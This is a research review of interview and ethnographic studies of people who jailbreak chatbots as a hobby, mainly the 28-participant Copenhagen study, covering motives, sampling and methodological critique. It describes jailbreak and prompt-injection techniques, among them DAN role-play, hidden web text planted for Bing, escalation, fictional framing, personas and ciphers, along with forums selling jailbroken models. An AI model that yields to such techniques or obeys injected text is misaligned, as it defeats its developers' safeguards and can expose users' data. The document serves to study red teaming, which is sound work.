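# Interview and Ethnographic Studies of People Who Jailbreak Chatbots as a Hobby

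## Chatbot jailbreaking and the methods used to study the people who do it

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a chatbot to produce output its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Many people write jailbreaks in their free time, unpaid, and post the results online for strangers to try. Since the end of 2022, researchers have interviewed these people, read their forums, surveyed ordinary chatbot users and run contests, mostly to find out why people write jailbreaks and what they learn from it.

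### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The model learns to refuse certain requests only later, when the developer trains it further on example conversations and human judgements of its replies, and rewards it for refusing.

Developers then add more safeguards around the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by over 100 experts, gives an example with four layers: a safety-trained model, a filter on what the user types, a filter on what the model writes, and monitoring for misuse. Every layer misses some attacks, and users sometimes get through by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In early 2026, the experts judged that the success rate of attacks had been falling but was still relatively high.

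*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, illustrates why rewording a request can work. OpenAI had traditionally trained its models to either comply fully with a request or refuse it outright. The researchers asked the company's o3 model a technical question about igniting a pyrotechnic compound in two wordings. The model answered fully when the question read like a dry engineering problem but refused when it sounded slightly more like a plan, although both wordings asked for the same information. Training had tied refusal to the request's apparent intent, which a jailbreaker can change by rewording it.

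With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI switched to judging the answer instead. During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. An unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a refusal that offers useful alternatives can score higher than a flat "no". The model can also give a partial answer, with general guidance but no operational detail. This change matters when reading the older interviews, because people who jailbroke chatbots in 2022 and 2023 mostly faced flat refusals and so could usually tell at a glance whether an attempt had worked.

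### Jailbreaking, prompt injection and red teaming

Metz (2023), in *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*, a Bloomberg story that Fortune also carried, reported two harmless experiments by Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The experiments illustrate the difference between a jailbreak and a prompt injection.

When Riedl asked ChatGPT to predict the winner of the US men's college basketball tournament, it declined. He then used a jailbreak prompt and eventually got it to pick Gonzaga University. In jailbreaking, users write prompts to get a model past a restriction and read the result themselves.

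In his other experiment, Riedl added false details to his own web page in white text, which human visitors could not see but Microsoft's Bing chatbot could read. One detail listed Roko's Basilisk, an evil AI from a thought experiment, among his notable friends. A day or two later, he got Bing to name Roko as his friend. This is a mild case of prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source overrides the instructions an application's developer gave the model. Attackers can plant commands instead of false facts, for instance in an email that an AI assistant will read, to make the assistant leak its owner's private data. In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, still called prompt injection an unsolved problem (quoted in Willison, 2025, *Prompt injection*).

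People often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Simon Willison, a software developer who has blogged about both since 2022, was still complaining about the confusion in the headline of Willison (2024). NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes the terms much as he does. Its glossary defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's primary user to get around restrictions on output, while prompt injection exploits the way an application joins untrusted text to a prompt written by a more trusted party. The categories can overlap, since a user who types into somebody else's application may be the untrusted source.

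Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses so that someone can fix them. Riedl's basketball question would have been red teaming if he had asked it on OpenAI's behalf, to check whether the forecasts favoured certain universities, and had then given the company the wording that worked. The term comes from military war games, in which a red team played the enemy. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces its later move into cybersecurity and then AI. Companies now employ people to do it. According to NVIDIA's *Defining LLM Red Teaming*, the chipmaker has staff attack its models before release and postpones the release if a model does badly.

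How much structure "red teaming" implies is disputed. NIST reserves the term for a "structured testing effort", which would exclude most people who experiment with chatbots in their spare time. *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023), an interview study with 28 participants, uses it for nearly everything the participants did, whether as a hobby or a job. Readers who apply NIST's definition to that study will imagine a much more organised activity than the one it describes.

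### Who counts as a hobbyist

Here, a hobbyist is someone who jailbreaks mainly in their own time and is not employed to do it, though they may later get paid. Some cases are hard to classify. Riedl studies human-centred AI professionally, but nobody assigned him the basketball question. Alex Albert, a 22-year-old computer science student whom Metz interviewed, collected jailbreaks on his own website and ran a newsletter that he said had several thousand followers, so his hobby closely resembled preparation for a career. One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed said he hoped somebody would hire him to jailbreak.

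Companies also made it harder to separate hobbyists from professionals. Developers urgently needed people who could break their models, and the obvious candidates were those already doing it in public. In 2023 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, shared one of Albert's posts and wrote that the company was considering a bounty programme, which would pay people for reporting flaws. Bounty hunters may expect payment without having an employer. Hobbyists' work also influenced professionals, some of whom told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they took up building test sets after watching the jailbreaks that users shared. "Hobbyist" therefore describes how someone spends their time at a given moment, but it is a poor guide to skill, and people move in and out of the category.

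### The winter of 2022, and some older pastimes

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Within a week, *A new AI game* (Willison, 2022) invited readers to talk the chatbot into listing ideas for crimes. Players had to start a new chat by asking for the ideas directly and receiving a polite refusal. The rules required this because the refusal stayed in the conversation and made the model harder to trick. Willison found the game "gloriously entertaining", and his readers needed only a free account to play.

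Others were already posting screenshots of their successes on Twitter and Reddit. Vice's *People are 'Jailbreaking' ChatGPT to Make It Endorse Racism, Conspiracies* described one of the named methods, DAN ("Do Anything Now"), in which users told ChatGPT to play a character who supposedly had no rules to follow. By the following spring the participants included anonymous Reddit users, tech workers and university professors. Inie and colleagues attributed jailbreaking's rapid spread to a low barrier to entry. Attacks on earlier machine-learning systems, such as altering an image so that a classifier mislabels it, took technical skill, whereas people can write a jailbreak in ordinary language and tell whether it worked by reading the reply.

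In Metz's story, Jenna Burrell, director of research at the nonprofit Data & Society, places Albert and people like him in a long Silicon Valley tradition of breaking new tools that goes back at least to the phone phreaks of the 1950s. Phreaks explored and manipulated the telephone network, most famously by reproducing its control tones to make free calls. The word "jailbreak" comes from a later example, in which iPhone owners removed Apple's restrictions so they could add their own apps. Burrell saw mostly "playful hacker behavior" in chatbot jailbreaking but warned that people could use the same methods for less playful purposes. She also thought that jailbreaking gives people a sense of control over a new technology.

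Inie and colleagues add the breaking of copy protection on computer games, which many people did as an unpaid cat-and-mouse hobby, and the 1988 worm that brought down the early internet, which its author wrote "simply to see if it could be done". The word "playful" can mislead here, because the worm did harm even though its author's motive was harmless.

The comparison fits the curiosity and the race against the manufacturer, but it fits less well on what people get out of it. Phreaks got free calls and iPhone owners got better phones, whereas Willison's players got a list of crimes they had no intention of committing. iPhone owners also have the device in hand, while ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, so the company can change the model overnight and a method that worked one day may fail the next. An OpenAI spokesperson told Metz that the company encourages people to push the limits of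 its models, but that it may warn, suspend or ban users who keep breaking its policies. Burrell was giving a journalist an informed opinion, and finding out whether jailbreakers resemble phreaks requires interviewing and observing them.

### How researchers study them

Researchers mostly question jailbreakers through semi-structured interviews, in which the interviewer brings a list of questions but can reorder them, reword them and follow up on interesting answers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues held 22 such interviews with people who build collections of attack prompts. Inie and colleagues used a looser format. They explained the aims of their study only at the end of each conversation, and the explanation often prompted further discussion.

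No complete list of jailbreakers exists from which to sample at random, so researchers choose participants deliberately. In purposive sampling, they approach people who have the experience they want to study. Inie and colleagues began with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaking. In snowball sampling, researchers then ask each participant whom to approach next. These methods suit a small, scattered group, but they favour people who are visible, well connected and willing to talk. They will probably miss people who jailbreak alone and never post about it, as well as people who are hiding a crime.

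Another difficulty is that skilled people often cannot explain what they are doing. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge tacit, and researchers often get at it by having people think aloud while they work. Inie and colleagues had not planned to do this, but after their first interview they saw how much a concrete example helped, so they asked later participants to share a screen and attack a model live.

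The interviews leave a heap of transcripts. Grounded theory is a method for building an explanation out of such material without starting from a hypothesis to test, and its analysis goes through three stages of coding:

- Open coding: the researchers read the transcripts and attach short labels to passages. Inie and colleagues' labels include "motivation; curiosity", "metaphor: guard" and "strategy: urgency".
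- Axial coding: they cluster the labels into categories and work out how the categories relate, that is, what leads people to the activity, what they do, which circumstances shape it and what comes of it.
- Selective coding: they settle on one central category and arrange the others around it.

The researchers start analysis with the first interview, so early answers shape later questions. They stop recruiting at saturation, the point where new interviews add little to the categories. Saturation is a reasonable stopping rule, but it depends on who is interviewed. If the participants all know each other from the same few group chats, new interviews may add little only because the researchers have already heard what people in those chats have to say.

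In online ethnography, the researcher observes a community over a long period without interviewing its members, reading what they post and how others respond, as one study of jailbreakers on Reddit does. This records behaviour that people would forget to mention or would describe more flatteringly afterwards. It misses private channels and deleted posts, and the researcher usually cannot tell who is behind a username. Forum members, like interviewees, may also show off for their audience.

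### What these methods can and cannot show

Interviews and observation are good for finding people's reasons, the concepts they think with, and the range of things they do. For this, one unusual participant is as valuable as ten typical ones. Inie and colleagues argue that if one person does something a certain way, then that is a way of doing it. For the same reason, they mostly avoid exact counts and use words that stand for ranges: "most" is more than 14 of their 28 participants, "many" or "several" is 7 to 13, "some" is 4 to 6, and "few" is 2 or 3. Converting these to percentages of jailbreakers in general would be a mistake, because the sample was never meant to represent them.

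Measuring how common jailbreaking is requires a survey, because interviews with enthusiasts cannot show how many people do it. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025) reports that 28% of respondents had intentionally jailbroken a chatbot.

Interviews are weak evidence that a jailbreaking method works. A participant who is confident in a trick may have seen it succeed twice, on a model that the developer has since changed. A live demonstration is better evidence because one success proves that the safeguards can fail, but estimating the success rate requires running the same attack many times.

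It is hardest to establish whether people are telling the truth about their motives. Jailbreakers could lose their accounts, and "I was curious" sounds better than "I wanted followers". Inie and colleagues acknowledge that participants were unlikely to tell them about anything illegal, and say that their only data was what people *expressed*. Someone who answers "curiosity" may be right, but there is no way to check from the interview alone.

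## The 28-interview study: who took part and why they did it

*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, by Nanna Inie and colleagues, is the fullest account of why people jailbreak chatbots. Inie and Leon Derczynski, researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen, interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, when ChatGPT was at most two months old and jailbreaking had no agreed name. The team posted a preprint in November 2023, and the peer-reviewed journal PLOS One published the final version in January 2025. Some of the wording differs between the two versions, most importantly in the discussion of whether jailbreakers mean harm.

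The researchers interviewed people, while many others collected prompts. In *LLM red teamers*, a news story about the study, Dolan (2025) quotes Inie explaining that the wording of an attack rarely carries over from one model to another, but the strategies and reasoning behind it usually do.

### How they ran the interviews

The interviews took place over video call and produced 1,603 minutes of recordings, or about 57 minutes per person. The interviewers began each one by briefly explaining that the research was about how people generate undesirable outputs. They then asked participants what they called the activity, why they did it and what counted as a success. For the live demonstrations, the interviewers had a list of misbehaviours to suggest, including drug recipes, sexism and leaking someone's address.

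Inie and Derczynski tagged the first three transcripts together. They then invited one of those interviewees to join them as a researcher, because they thought his knowledge of "certain societal perspectives" would help. The three of them split ten more interviews, tagged another two together while agreeing on what the tags meant, and left the last 13 to Inie. They sorted the resulting 265 tags, which covered more than 2,000 highlighted passages, into 16 categories and a leftover group.

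The paper does not name the recruit, but he was almost certainly its third author, Jonathan Stray of the Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI. The acknowledgements list Stray among the participants, and the preprint by Inie and colleagues credits him with coding and writing but not with interviewing. An insider can catch misreadings that outsiders would miss, and his two co-authors had already tagged his interview before he joined. But he then helped to interpret what other people in a fairly small scene had said, in a paper that describes the scene as well-meaning. Having a second person tag each interview would have helped here, but one person working alone tagged 23 of the 28.

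### Who took part

The authors list job titles and employers separately from the numbered participants, so that readers cannot work out who is who. The employers include Microsoft, Google, the smaller AI companies Robust Intelligence and Scale AI, and several universities. The jobs include distinguished engineer, associate professor, artist, game designer and penetration tester (someone who breaks into computer systems to test their security). One participant did inventory at a cannabis farm, and another was not working.

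Participants gave only the first digit of their age. Thirteen were in their thirties, six in their twenties, five in their forties and two in their fifties, with one teenager and one person who did not say. Half reported a postgraduate degree, and eight of those were doctorates. Two listed high school as their highest education, one had dropped out of community college and one was self-taught. The typical participant was a well-educated man in his thirties, probably with a job in technology or research. This profile may reflect who posts prominently on Twitter more than who jailbreaks chatbots.

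Twenty-four of the 28 participants were men. The authors approached twelve non-male practitioners, but only four agreed to an interview. The authors suggest that the skew may arise because jailbreaking is a form of tinkering, and earlier research found that women express less interest than men in tinkering with technology. The refusals fit that explanation badly, because the eight who declined were practitioners too and so evidently did tinker. If all twelve had agreed, they would have made up a third of the sample instead of a seventh. The authors give no refusal rate for men, so it is unclear whether the non-male practitioners were unusually reluctant.

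Inie and colleagues defend the sample's size partly by saying that the population of people openly posting jailbreaks, in the busiest Slack, Discord and Twitter groups, was "relatively confined". That population soon looked bigger, when *Do Anything Now* (2023), a study of jailbreak prompts from 14 online sources, counted 803 user accounts that had created or shared them. Accounts don't correspond exactly to people, and some of the growth must have come after the interviews, since 28 of those accounts had been refining prompts for more than 100 days. Even so, the 28 interviewees, who were well-connected early posters, were a small part of that larger group.

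### Five traits and a disputed name

The researchers had no term for the activity when they started, so they asked participants what they called it. Six said "prompt engineering", the general term for crafting instructions to a model. Four said "red teaming", four "prompt injection", three "gaming" and three "hacking". Only two said "jailbreaking", and two said "exploitation of models". Many used more than one term, and participants gave at least 18 others, from "scrying" to "fairness evaluation". One person answered with a picture of a skull-faced figure conjuring shapes in a laboratory.

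The authors settled on "LLM red teaming" (LLM stands for large language model) because of five traits they found in the interviews:

1. It is limit-seeking. Participant 28, or P28 in the paper's numbering, said that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do something you want and its creators do not. Nobody did only this. The same people used chatbots to learn things, play games and look for the perfect recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries.
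2. It is non-malicious. Participants said they had no interest in doing harm or breaking the law.
3. It is manual. People write the prompts themselves instead of having a program generate them.
4. It is a team effort, even without a formal team, because people borrow and adapt each other's prompts.
5. It takes an alchemist mindset. People mix things together and see what happens, without claiming to understand why it works.

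Only four of the 28 participants used the name "red teaming", so it is largely the authors' choice. The authors rejected the most popular alternative, "prompt engineering", because it leaves out the adversarial part and implies more planning than most participants recognised in what they did. P07 said the work felt more like hacking at something "with a machete". But a red team works for the same side as the defenders, so anyone who accepts the name "red teaming" has already accepted that the people doing it are on the developers' side.

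Most of the five traits also partly reflect how the researchers chose participants. Limit-seeking is close to the definition of a jailbreak. The researchers say they were interested in manual attacks, which excluded people who automate them. They recruited from public discussions and through referrals, which tends to find people who cooperate. The alchemist mindset is more of a discovery, because nothing in the recruitment required the engineers and PhDs who took part to say that they did not understand what they were doing.

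### Fun, curiosity and concern

Inie and colleagues distinguish intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself, from extrinsic motivation, which means doing it for another reason, such as a reward. They report that most participants were mainly intrinsically motivated and attacked models in their own time.

Most participants did it simply for fun. "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" said P20. Failed attempts were often fun too. P13 wanted a fight scene between Tom Bombadil, from *The Lord of the Rings*, and Drax, a Marvel character, but couldn't get one. P13 then asked for a story in which the two sat in the woods and discussed their feelings, and the model had them giving each other "manly hugs". P13 found this much more entertaining than the fight would have been.

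Curiosity is hard to separate from fun. P07 would wonder whether a model would do a particular thing, try variations, and get "trapped for an hour or two" in what he called a sort of trance. Others were curious in a more serious way. P27 was trying to work out "how this affects me", and P13 had never come across a technology in such a moral grey area in their whole career. For some, the models were a new medium for art.

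Many participants also worried about what would happen if nobody attacked the models in public. P10 did not want anyone, including Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to believe that Altman had increasingly powerful AI under control. He wanted people to see that "when faced with a clever opponent, these things will break down immediately".

The authors count concern as an intrinsic motivation, but it does not fit their own definition. P10 was trying to change other people's minds, which is a purpose outside the activity. If concern were classed as extrinsic, the abstract's claim that red teaming is "highly intrinsically motivated" would depend on fun and curiosity. Those would probably support it, but the study would then describe people who enjoy red teaming and, in many cases, also want something from it.

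### Work and social credit

Some participants worked on professional red teams or did research in security, safety or language processing, so attacking models was part of their job or close to it. P02 saw it as necessary for staying employed in the field: "I better start understanding what is going on here quick". P07 lost whole hours to curiosity but also said he wanted somebody to hire him to do this, which is a reason not to sort jailbreakers into types by motive.

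Many also mentioned social credit, either for contributing something useful or for getting attention online. One participant asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of the *Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result on Twitter.

The interviewers asked everyone an open question about the purpose of the activity, but they also asked specifically about external motives, and the interview guide in the preprint by Inie and colleagues gives "maybe just a cool story" as an example. The specific question may have led more participants to mention attention, though the higher number may also be closer to the truth. Either way, it is a reason not to read much into the fact that fun came up more readily.

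### What they were trying to get

The study distinguishes motivations from goals. A motivation is the accumulated past experience that drives someone to want something. A goal lies in the future, and a person can work towards it and measure whether they have reached it. Someone can stay curious for years and have a different goal every evening. The distinction is useful because goals shape what people try. P10 said that a large part of the difficulty was finding something worth doing. With an actual goal, P10 said, "I'm full of ideas".

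Some jailbreaks were games with a known objective, such as getting the model to suggest crimes, explain how to raise the dead or describe how to turn the world into paper clips. (The last comes from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a harmless aim to a catastrophic end.) P13 challenged friends and family to play. Five of the eight games listed in the paper came from P13, and another, getting a recipe for methamphetamine, was also on the interviewers' own list of suggested misbehaviours. The eight games are therefore not a reliable record of what hobbyists usually attempt.

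Other participants wanted content to post or perform. P11 had done improvisational theatre, and for him publishing an exchange and responding to the replies was part of the play. Fun and social credit are hard to separate in his case, because he enjoyed having an audience.

The remaining goal was to discover risks, which the authors group into security holes, bias, toxic language and untruthfulness. Both professionals and hobbyists had this goal. P13 wanted software developers to know about prompt injection because, as long as nobody could fix it, there were applications they should not build.

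### Doubts about which harms matter

Several participants doubted that chatbots saying offensive things, the focus of early press coverage of jailbreaks, was the most important problem. P18 thought it mattered commercially, for instance in customer support, but was "less convinced" that it had any deep theoretical importance. P10 said he did not think people cared whether an AI said racist things. He cared about whether developers can stop an AI from doing something when they try to, and offensive output was a convenient test of that.

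P10's argument explains why someone might spend an evening extracting a slur they have no use for, but it does not show that the slur is harmless. Other participants worried about bias, including models that work worse for some groups, whose members can't treat the output as a test. P18 described a cultural divide over whether to worry about "murder bots" or "racist bots", and called it silly because nobody knew how to prevent either.

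The harms that participants raised most often were misinformation, automated hacking and the ease of getting into any system that takes instructions in ordinary language. One distinction in their examples was whether the user was trying to get harmful output. Someone who has to goad a model for twenty turns before it says something toxic is unlikely to be shocked by the result. But if a model reveals private information after twenty turns, the effort hardly matters, because the information has still been exposed.

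They also distinguished the person who writes the prompt from the person harmed by the output. If a private chatbot says something rude and only the user sees it, "who cares, right?" said P13, but it was different when people tricked social media bots into insulting strangers. The person writing the prompt can also be harmed. When P04 described some ordinary problems to a counselling model he was testing, it told him he should probably kill himself.

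Inie and colleagues say their table of harms is not exhaustive, because they did not ask about harms directly. It is also lopsided, since 12 of its 15 entries come at least partly from participant P04 or P13. The table is good evidence that jailbreakers think about harm in more detail than the word "prank" suggests, but it doesn't reliably show what they worry about as a group.

### Testing the "non-malicious" finding

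In the preprint, Inie and colleagues called this trait "vanilla attacks", after P23's remark that "lots of harm is done in pretty vanilla kind of attacks". P23 was talking about methods and meant that an attack can do damage without malware. The researchers used the remark to introduce a claim about intentions, that no participant had shown any interest in crime during long, frank private conversations.

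The final version is more careful. It drops the quotation, renames the trait "non-malicious intent" and says that participants were not interested in doing harm "according to themselves". Inie and colleagues concede that people would hardly confess a crime to an interviewer, but reply that they were studying the open sharing of jailbreaks. They argue that secret jailbreaking would not count as red teaming, because "ethical hackers" do red teaming and it only imitates real attacks. They consider red teaming "inherently non-malicious", although jailbreaking can be malicious.

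Excluding malicious people works as a definition of red teaming, but it makes the finding that red teamers are not malicious circular, because no interview could have shown otherwise. Under the study's general definition of the activity, people must also share their outputs for the benefit of model development and public knowledge. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to write scam emails and tells nobody therefore falls outside the theory and can't be a counterexample to it.

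Openness is also weaker evidence of good intentions than the reply assumes, because criminals share things openly too. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, examined 97,895 threads related to AI on cybercrime forums from November 2022 to December 2025. One cluster was about jailbreaks and ways around safeguards. Sellers openly advertised supposedly jailbroken models for illegal use. In the first quarter of 2023, within weeks of the last interviews in the Copenhagen study, one seller promised an alternative to ChatGPT that would help with anything criminal.

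The forums show that the interviews left out a population of malicious jailbreakers, and that asking whether people share openly would not have screened this group out. They do not show that the group was large or effective. Hughes and colleagues found very little discussion of whether these products were useful, and WormGPT, the best-known one, never featured in more than about 25 threads at a time. A forum post also does not prove a crime.

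The interviews support only the finding that, in the winter of 2022, some people jailbroke chatbots in public and gave harmless or public-spirited reasons for it, and nothing in the interviews contradicted them. That still rules out the view that anyone who jailbreaks a chatbot must be after something illegal.

Harmless intentions can also lead to harmful results, as in an incident P13 described. Someone showed P13 a website that generated illustrated children's stories. P13 did not attack it but explained how an attack would work. The other person then tried it, and the site began producing pictures of people being beheaded.

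NVIDIA, where Derczynski also works, lists the trait as "never malicious", omitting the authors' qualification that this is what participants said about themselves. The IT University of Copenhagen's *New ITU research analyses attacks on Large Language Models* makes the opposite mistake. It opens by asking about the profile of someone who tries to use language models "for malicious purposes", although the study's definition excludes such people.

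### Hobbyists, professionals and vague numbers

The study also mixes hobbyists with professionals, which makes it harder to learn about hobbyists in particular. Going by the paper's ranges, about four to six participants belonged to company red teams. Readers can't separate the two groups because the researchers protected participants' identities. P23, for example, says "we" when recalling how rarely an attack had failed, but the researchers don't say whether P23 attacked models for a living. Nobody outside the team can therefore check whether the hobbyists had fun and the professionals worried, or the reverse.

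The vague counts make this worse. In their preprint, Inie and colleagues defend them by jokingly asking whether one participant who is strongly concerned about language models and another who is slightly concerned add up to one and a half concerned participants. This is a fair point about how strongly people feel, but it is less convincing about whether someone mentioned a motive at all, which is easy to count. The researchers did count the names participants used for the activity.

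They also apply their ranges loosely. They write that "most" participants attacked models simply for fun, but also that "many", which they use to mean fewer than half, named curiosity or play as a major motivation. Perhaps the word "major" explains the difference. They use "many" for both concern and social credit, so readers can't tell which was more common. The safest reading is that all of these motives were present and that fun was widespread.

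### A snapshot from the first two months

The authors call the study a snapshot of late 2022 and early 2023. Many of the techniques participants demonstrated had stopped working on the most popular models by the time the paper came out, partly because people shared them so openly that developers could block them. Inie told Dolan that the general theory had still held up well between the interviews and publication.

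She was talking about strategies and techniques, and there is less reason to expect the mix of motives to stay the same. Fun and curiosity are natural motives for people using a two-month-old chatbot. Paid work was also scarce, since formal red teams for language models barely existed. By 2025 that had changed. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of 17 red teamers at companies and universities, includes a 22-year-old who did outsourced red teaming for a technology company. People who build attack datasets told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues that they wanted to fill technical or regulatory gaps, which sounds more like a job than anything P20 said. Some of the 28 may well have moved into paid work, but the interviews stop in January 2023.

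## The 28-interview study: how participants explained their methods

Inie and Derczynski also asked participants how they jailbroke models. The answers were vivid and often contradictory, and some participants admitted they didn't know why their methods worked. The tricks date from the winter of 2022 and are now mostly outdated. The explanations matter more because they guide what hobbyists try next.

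### Pictures of the model

Inie and colleagues collected the metaphors that participants used for attacking a model and grouped them by the kind of thing each implied the model was. They did not trace how the metaphors affected what participants did next, so the last column of this table is an inference.

| The model as | Participants' words | What it suggests trying |
|---|---|---|
| Fortress | "Getting around the walls" (P10), "Backdoors in the system" (P03) | Look for a gap the builders left unguarded |
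| Object in space | "Pushing it into a corner" (P15) | Keep up the pressure over several messages |
| Vehicle | "Steering the model" (P05), "Hijacking" (P26) | Let it keep moving, but change where it is going |
| Landscape | Not getting "stuck in the local maxima" (P26) | When small changes stop helping, start somewhere very different |
| Material | "let's try to bend it" (P02) | Apply different stresses and see where it gives |
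| Deity | "Invoking GPT-3" (P20) | Find the right ritual words |
| Cake | "Morality has been baked into this thing" (P13) | Stop looking for a removable safety layer |
| Captive or servant | "It's difficult to get it to break out" (P25) | Help it escape, or give it orders |

Participants used the fortress metaphor most often, followed by the object in space. Inie and colleagues think the fortress supports their choice of the name "red teaming", since a red team looks for holes in a defence. This support is weak because "backdoor" and "bypass" are everyday words in computer security, where some of the participants worked. Similarly, P26's "gradient descent", which the researchers put under landscape, is the standard name for a procedure that trains models. These participants may just have been using familiar technical terms. The researchers also had to use some judgement in grouping the metaphors,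 and they put P28's "boundary crossing" under both fortress and landscape.

Still, these ways of picturing the safeguards lead to different expectations. P02 began to describe an ethics layer that the developers had put on top of the model, then corrected himself and said they had baked it in. Each description is partly right, since chatbots have both external filters and trained refusals. A trained tendency to refuse can return in the next reply even after a prompt has worked. Someone who pictures only an outer layer will instead expect everything to be available once they are past it.

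The metaphors that treat the model as a captive are the odd ones, because they cast the jailbreaker as either a rescuer or a master. P25 talked about helping the model break out, while P08 wanted to force it to correct what it had done. Another participant talked about subjugating AI agents, then asked the interviewers not to attach his name to that remark.

### Magic and alchemy

P19 liked to call prompts "spells" and models "demons". He had picked up the vocabulary in group chats with other Twitter users and thought it came from a meme that machine learning is more like alchemy than science. The meme probably goes back to NIPS 2017, a large machine-learning conference, where the researcher Ali Rahimi complained in an award speech that the field had become "alchemy". According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he meant that researchers relied more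 and more on tricks that worked well but they understood very poorly.

Rahimi meant the comparison as a criticism of his colleagues, but P19 thought it was good for people because it kept them from "believing your own hype about these models and their capabilities". Someone whose trick works five times in a row can start to feel that they understand the model, and then start explaining to others how it works. Calling the trick a spell reminds them that they know only that it worked. P19 disliked the word "toolbox" for the same reason, since people know what a tool does. He preferred a "pile of powders and potions".

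Simon Willison, whom the researchers thank as one of their participants, had already considered the risks of the spell-casting metaphor in *Is the AI spell-casting metaphor harmful or helpful?* (Willison, 2022). He had used it to tell other programmers that no manual would predict what a prompt does, so they would have to try fragments, combine the ones that worked, and slowly build up an intuition. But he had become convinced that it could harm the public, who might conclude that AI systems are permanently beyond their understanding and control, and he decided to save it for people with a technical background. P19's argument seems to need the same restriction, because "it's just magic" is a modest claim only to someone who already knows that it's software.

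Many participants talked like alchemists, but some worked quite differently. P09 planned attacks on a grid, with types of attack along one side and attributes such as gender and age along the other, to see where the model was most likely to fail. P26 set up tests in which he knew the right answer in advance. An alchemist mindset is evidently not necessary, although Inie and colleagues go further than P19 and say that red teaming *requires* one.

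The title of the study comes from the same vocabulary. P19 said that "you want to summon the thing first" and only then get it to do something. The summoning is the opening prompt, which describes a scene or sets a task. In a harmless version, a user might describe a grumpy sea captain and then ask the captain about the weather. This order suits a program that predicts text, because the opening changes which continuations are likely before the user makes the request. P19 did not offer that explanation himself. He said he didn't know, and that no analogy would fit perfectly.

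### Five families of methods

The researchers sorted what participants did into five families, which contain 12 strategies and 35 techniques. They named the strategies themselves but took most of the technique names from the participants.

**Language** is the largest family, with three strategies and 15 techniques that change how a request looks without changing its meaning. One strategy uses code or a cipher, for example to turn a plain list into a database table. Another is prompt injection, in which the attacker's text imitates instructions from the developer. The third, stylizing, was the only one that every participant described. It includes writing formally, writing in a servile tone, swapping in synonyms, using capitals to suggest urgency and giving the model examples to continue.

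**Rhetoric** has two strategies and five techniques, and the attacker treats the model much like a person who might be persuaded. The first strategy, persuasion, includes distracting the model with an unrelated task, claiming to be on the side of good, and escalating. P24 used escalation to get a plan for turning the world into paper clips. He first asked how to get more paper clips for himself, received sensible advice about building a factory, and kept raising the quantity. Attackers use the other strategy, Socratic questioning, mostly to look for bias. They ask an innocent-sounding question that hints at a group of people and see whether the model supplies the stereotype.

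**Possible worlds** is the smallest family, with two strategies and three techniques. The attacker describes a setting with different physics or ethics, in which the output they want would be normal. P02's example was a Roman gladiator fight, where characters would naturally talk about killing their opponents. Others had the model imitate a computer that doesn't exist. One participant preferred this to a real computer because he could get rid of a bug by telling the model it was gone.

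**Fictionalizing** includes three strategies and seven techniques. It borrows existing genres and characters instead of inventing a whole world. One participant, P13, got instructions for raising the dead by asking for them as a poem. Others gave the model a persona, took on a role themselves, or redirected a story already under way.

**Stratagems** (two strategies and five techniques) change how the attacker uses the system. People asked for another reply to the same prompt, turned up the setting that controls how random the replies are, or asked the model itself how to improve a prompt. They also abandoned conversations that had gone wrong. P10 gave the example of a story where the model had introduced werewolves. He saw no hope of steering it back, so he would undo the model's replies until the werewolves were gone.

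The taxonomy works well as a list of ideas but less well as a set of distinct categories. One of its 35 techniques, the use of special markers that signal the end of a text, is counted twice because it appears under two strategies. P14's advice to write like a professor appears in the language family as formal language and in the fictionalizing family as claiming authority. Some entries aren't specific to jailbreaking. Giving a model examples, for instance, is ordinary advice for getting better answers. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that the list covers only what came up in their interviews.

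They also argue that later taxonomies confirm theirs, because most of the categories overlap. The overlap would be stronger evidence if the taxonomies were independent, but jailbreakers copied one another in public, and at least one later team sorted 78 prompts from a public jailbreak website. The teams may have found the same categories because they were looking at the same popular tricks.

### Working it out while doing it

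Most participants who did not red team professionally spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. Few had a strategy in the military sense. P27 called the tasks "one-off" problems, and usually either the goal or the model was new.

Inie and colleagues call these *wicked problems*, a term Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber introduced in 1973 for social planning problems. A wicked problem has no clear stopping point and no complete list of possible solutions, and it can be seen as a symptom of another problem. Jailbreaking fits this description fairly well. People stop when the output seems "good enough", nobody can list all the prompts that might work, and a successful jailbreak is a symptom of how hard it is to train a model to refuse reliably.

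The researchers repeat Rittel and Webber's claim that every solution to a wicked problem is a one-shot operation, but this criterion fits jailbreaking badly. Rittel and Webber meant that planners can't learn by trial and error, because a motorway built in the wrong place has already changed people's lives. A jailbreaker whose prompt fails can open a new chat and try again with almost no consequences. Some of the games also have a clear finish, such as getting the model to explain how to raise the dead.

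The researchers describe the participants' working style as *reflection-in-action*, the philosopher Donald Schön's term for how skilled people think in the middle of a task. Such people treat the case as unique, make a move, see what happens and adjust, so a single attempt both explores the problem and tests a hunch about it. The participants can work this way because retrying takes little effort.

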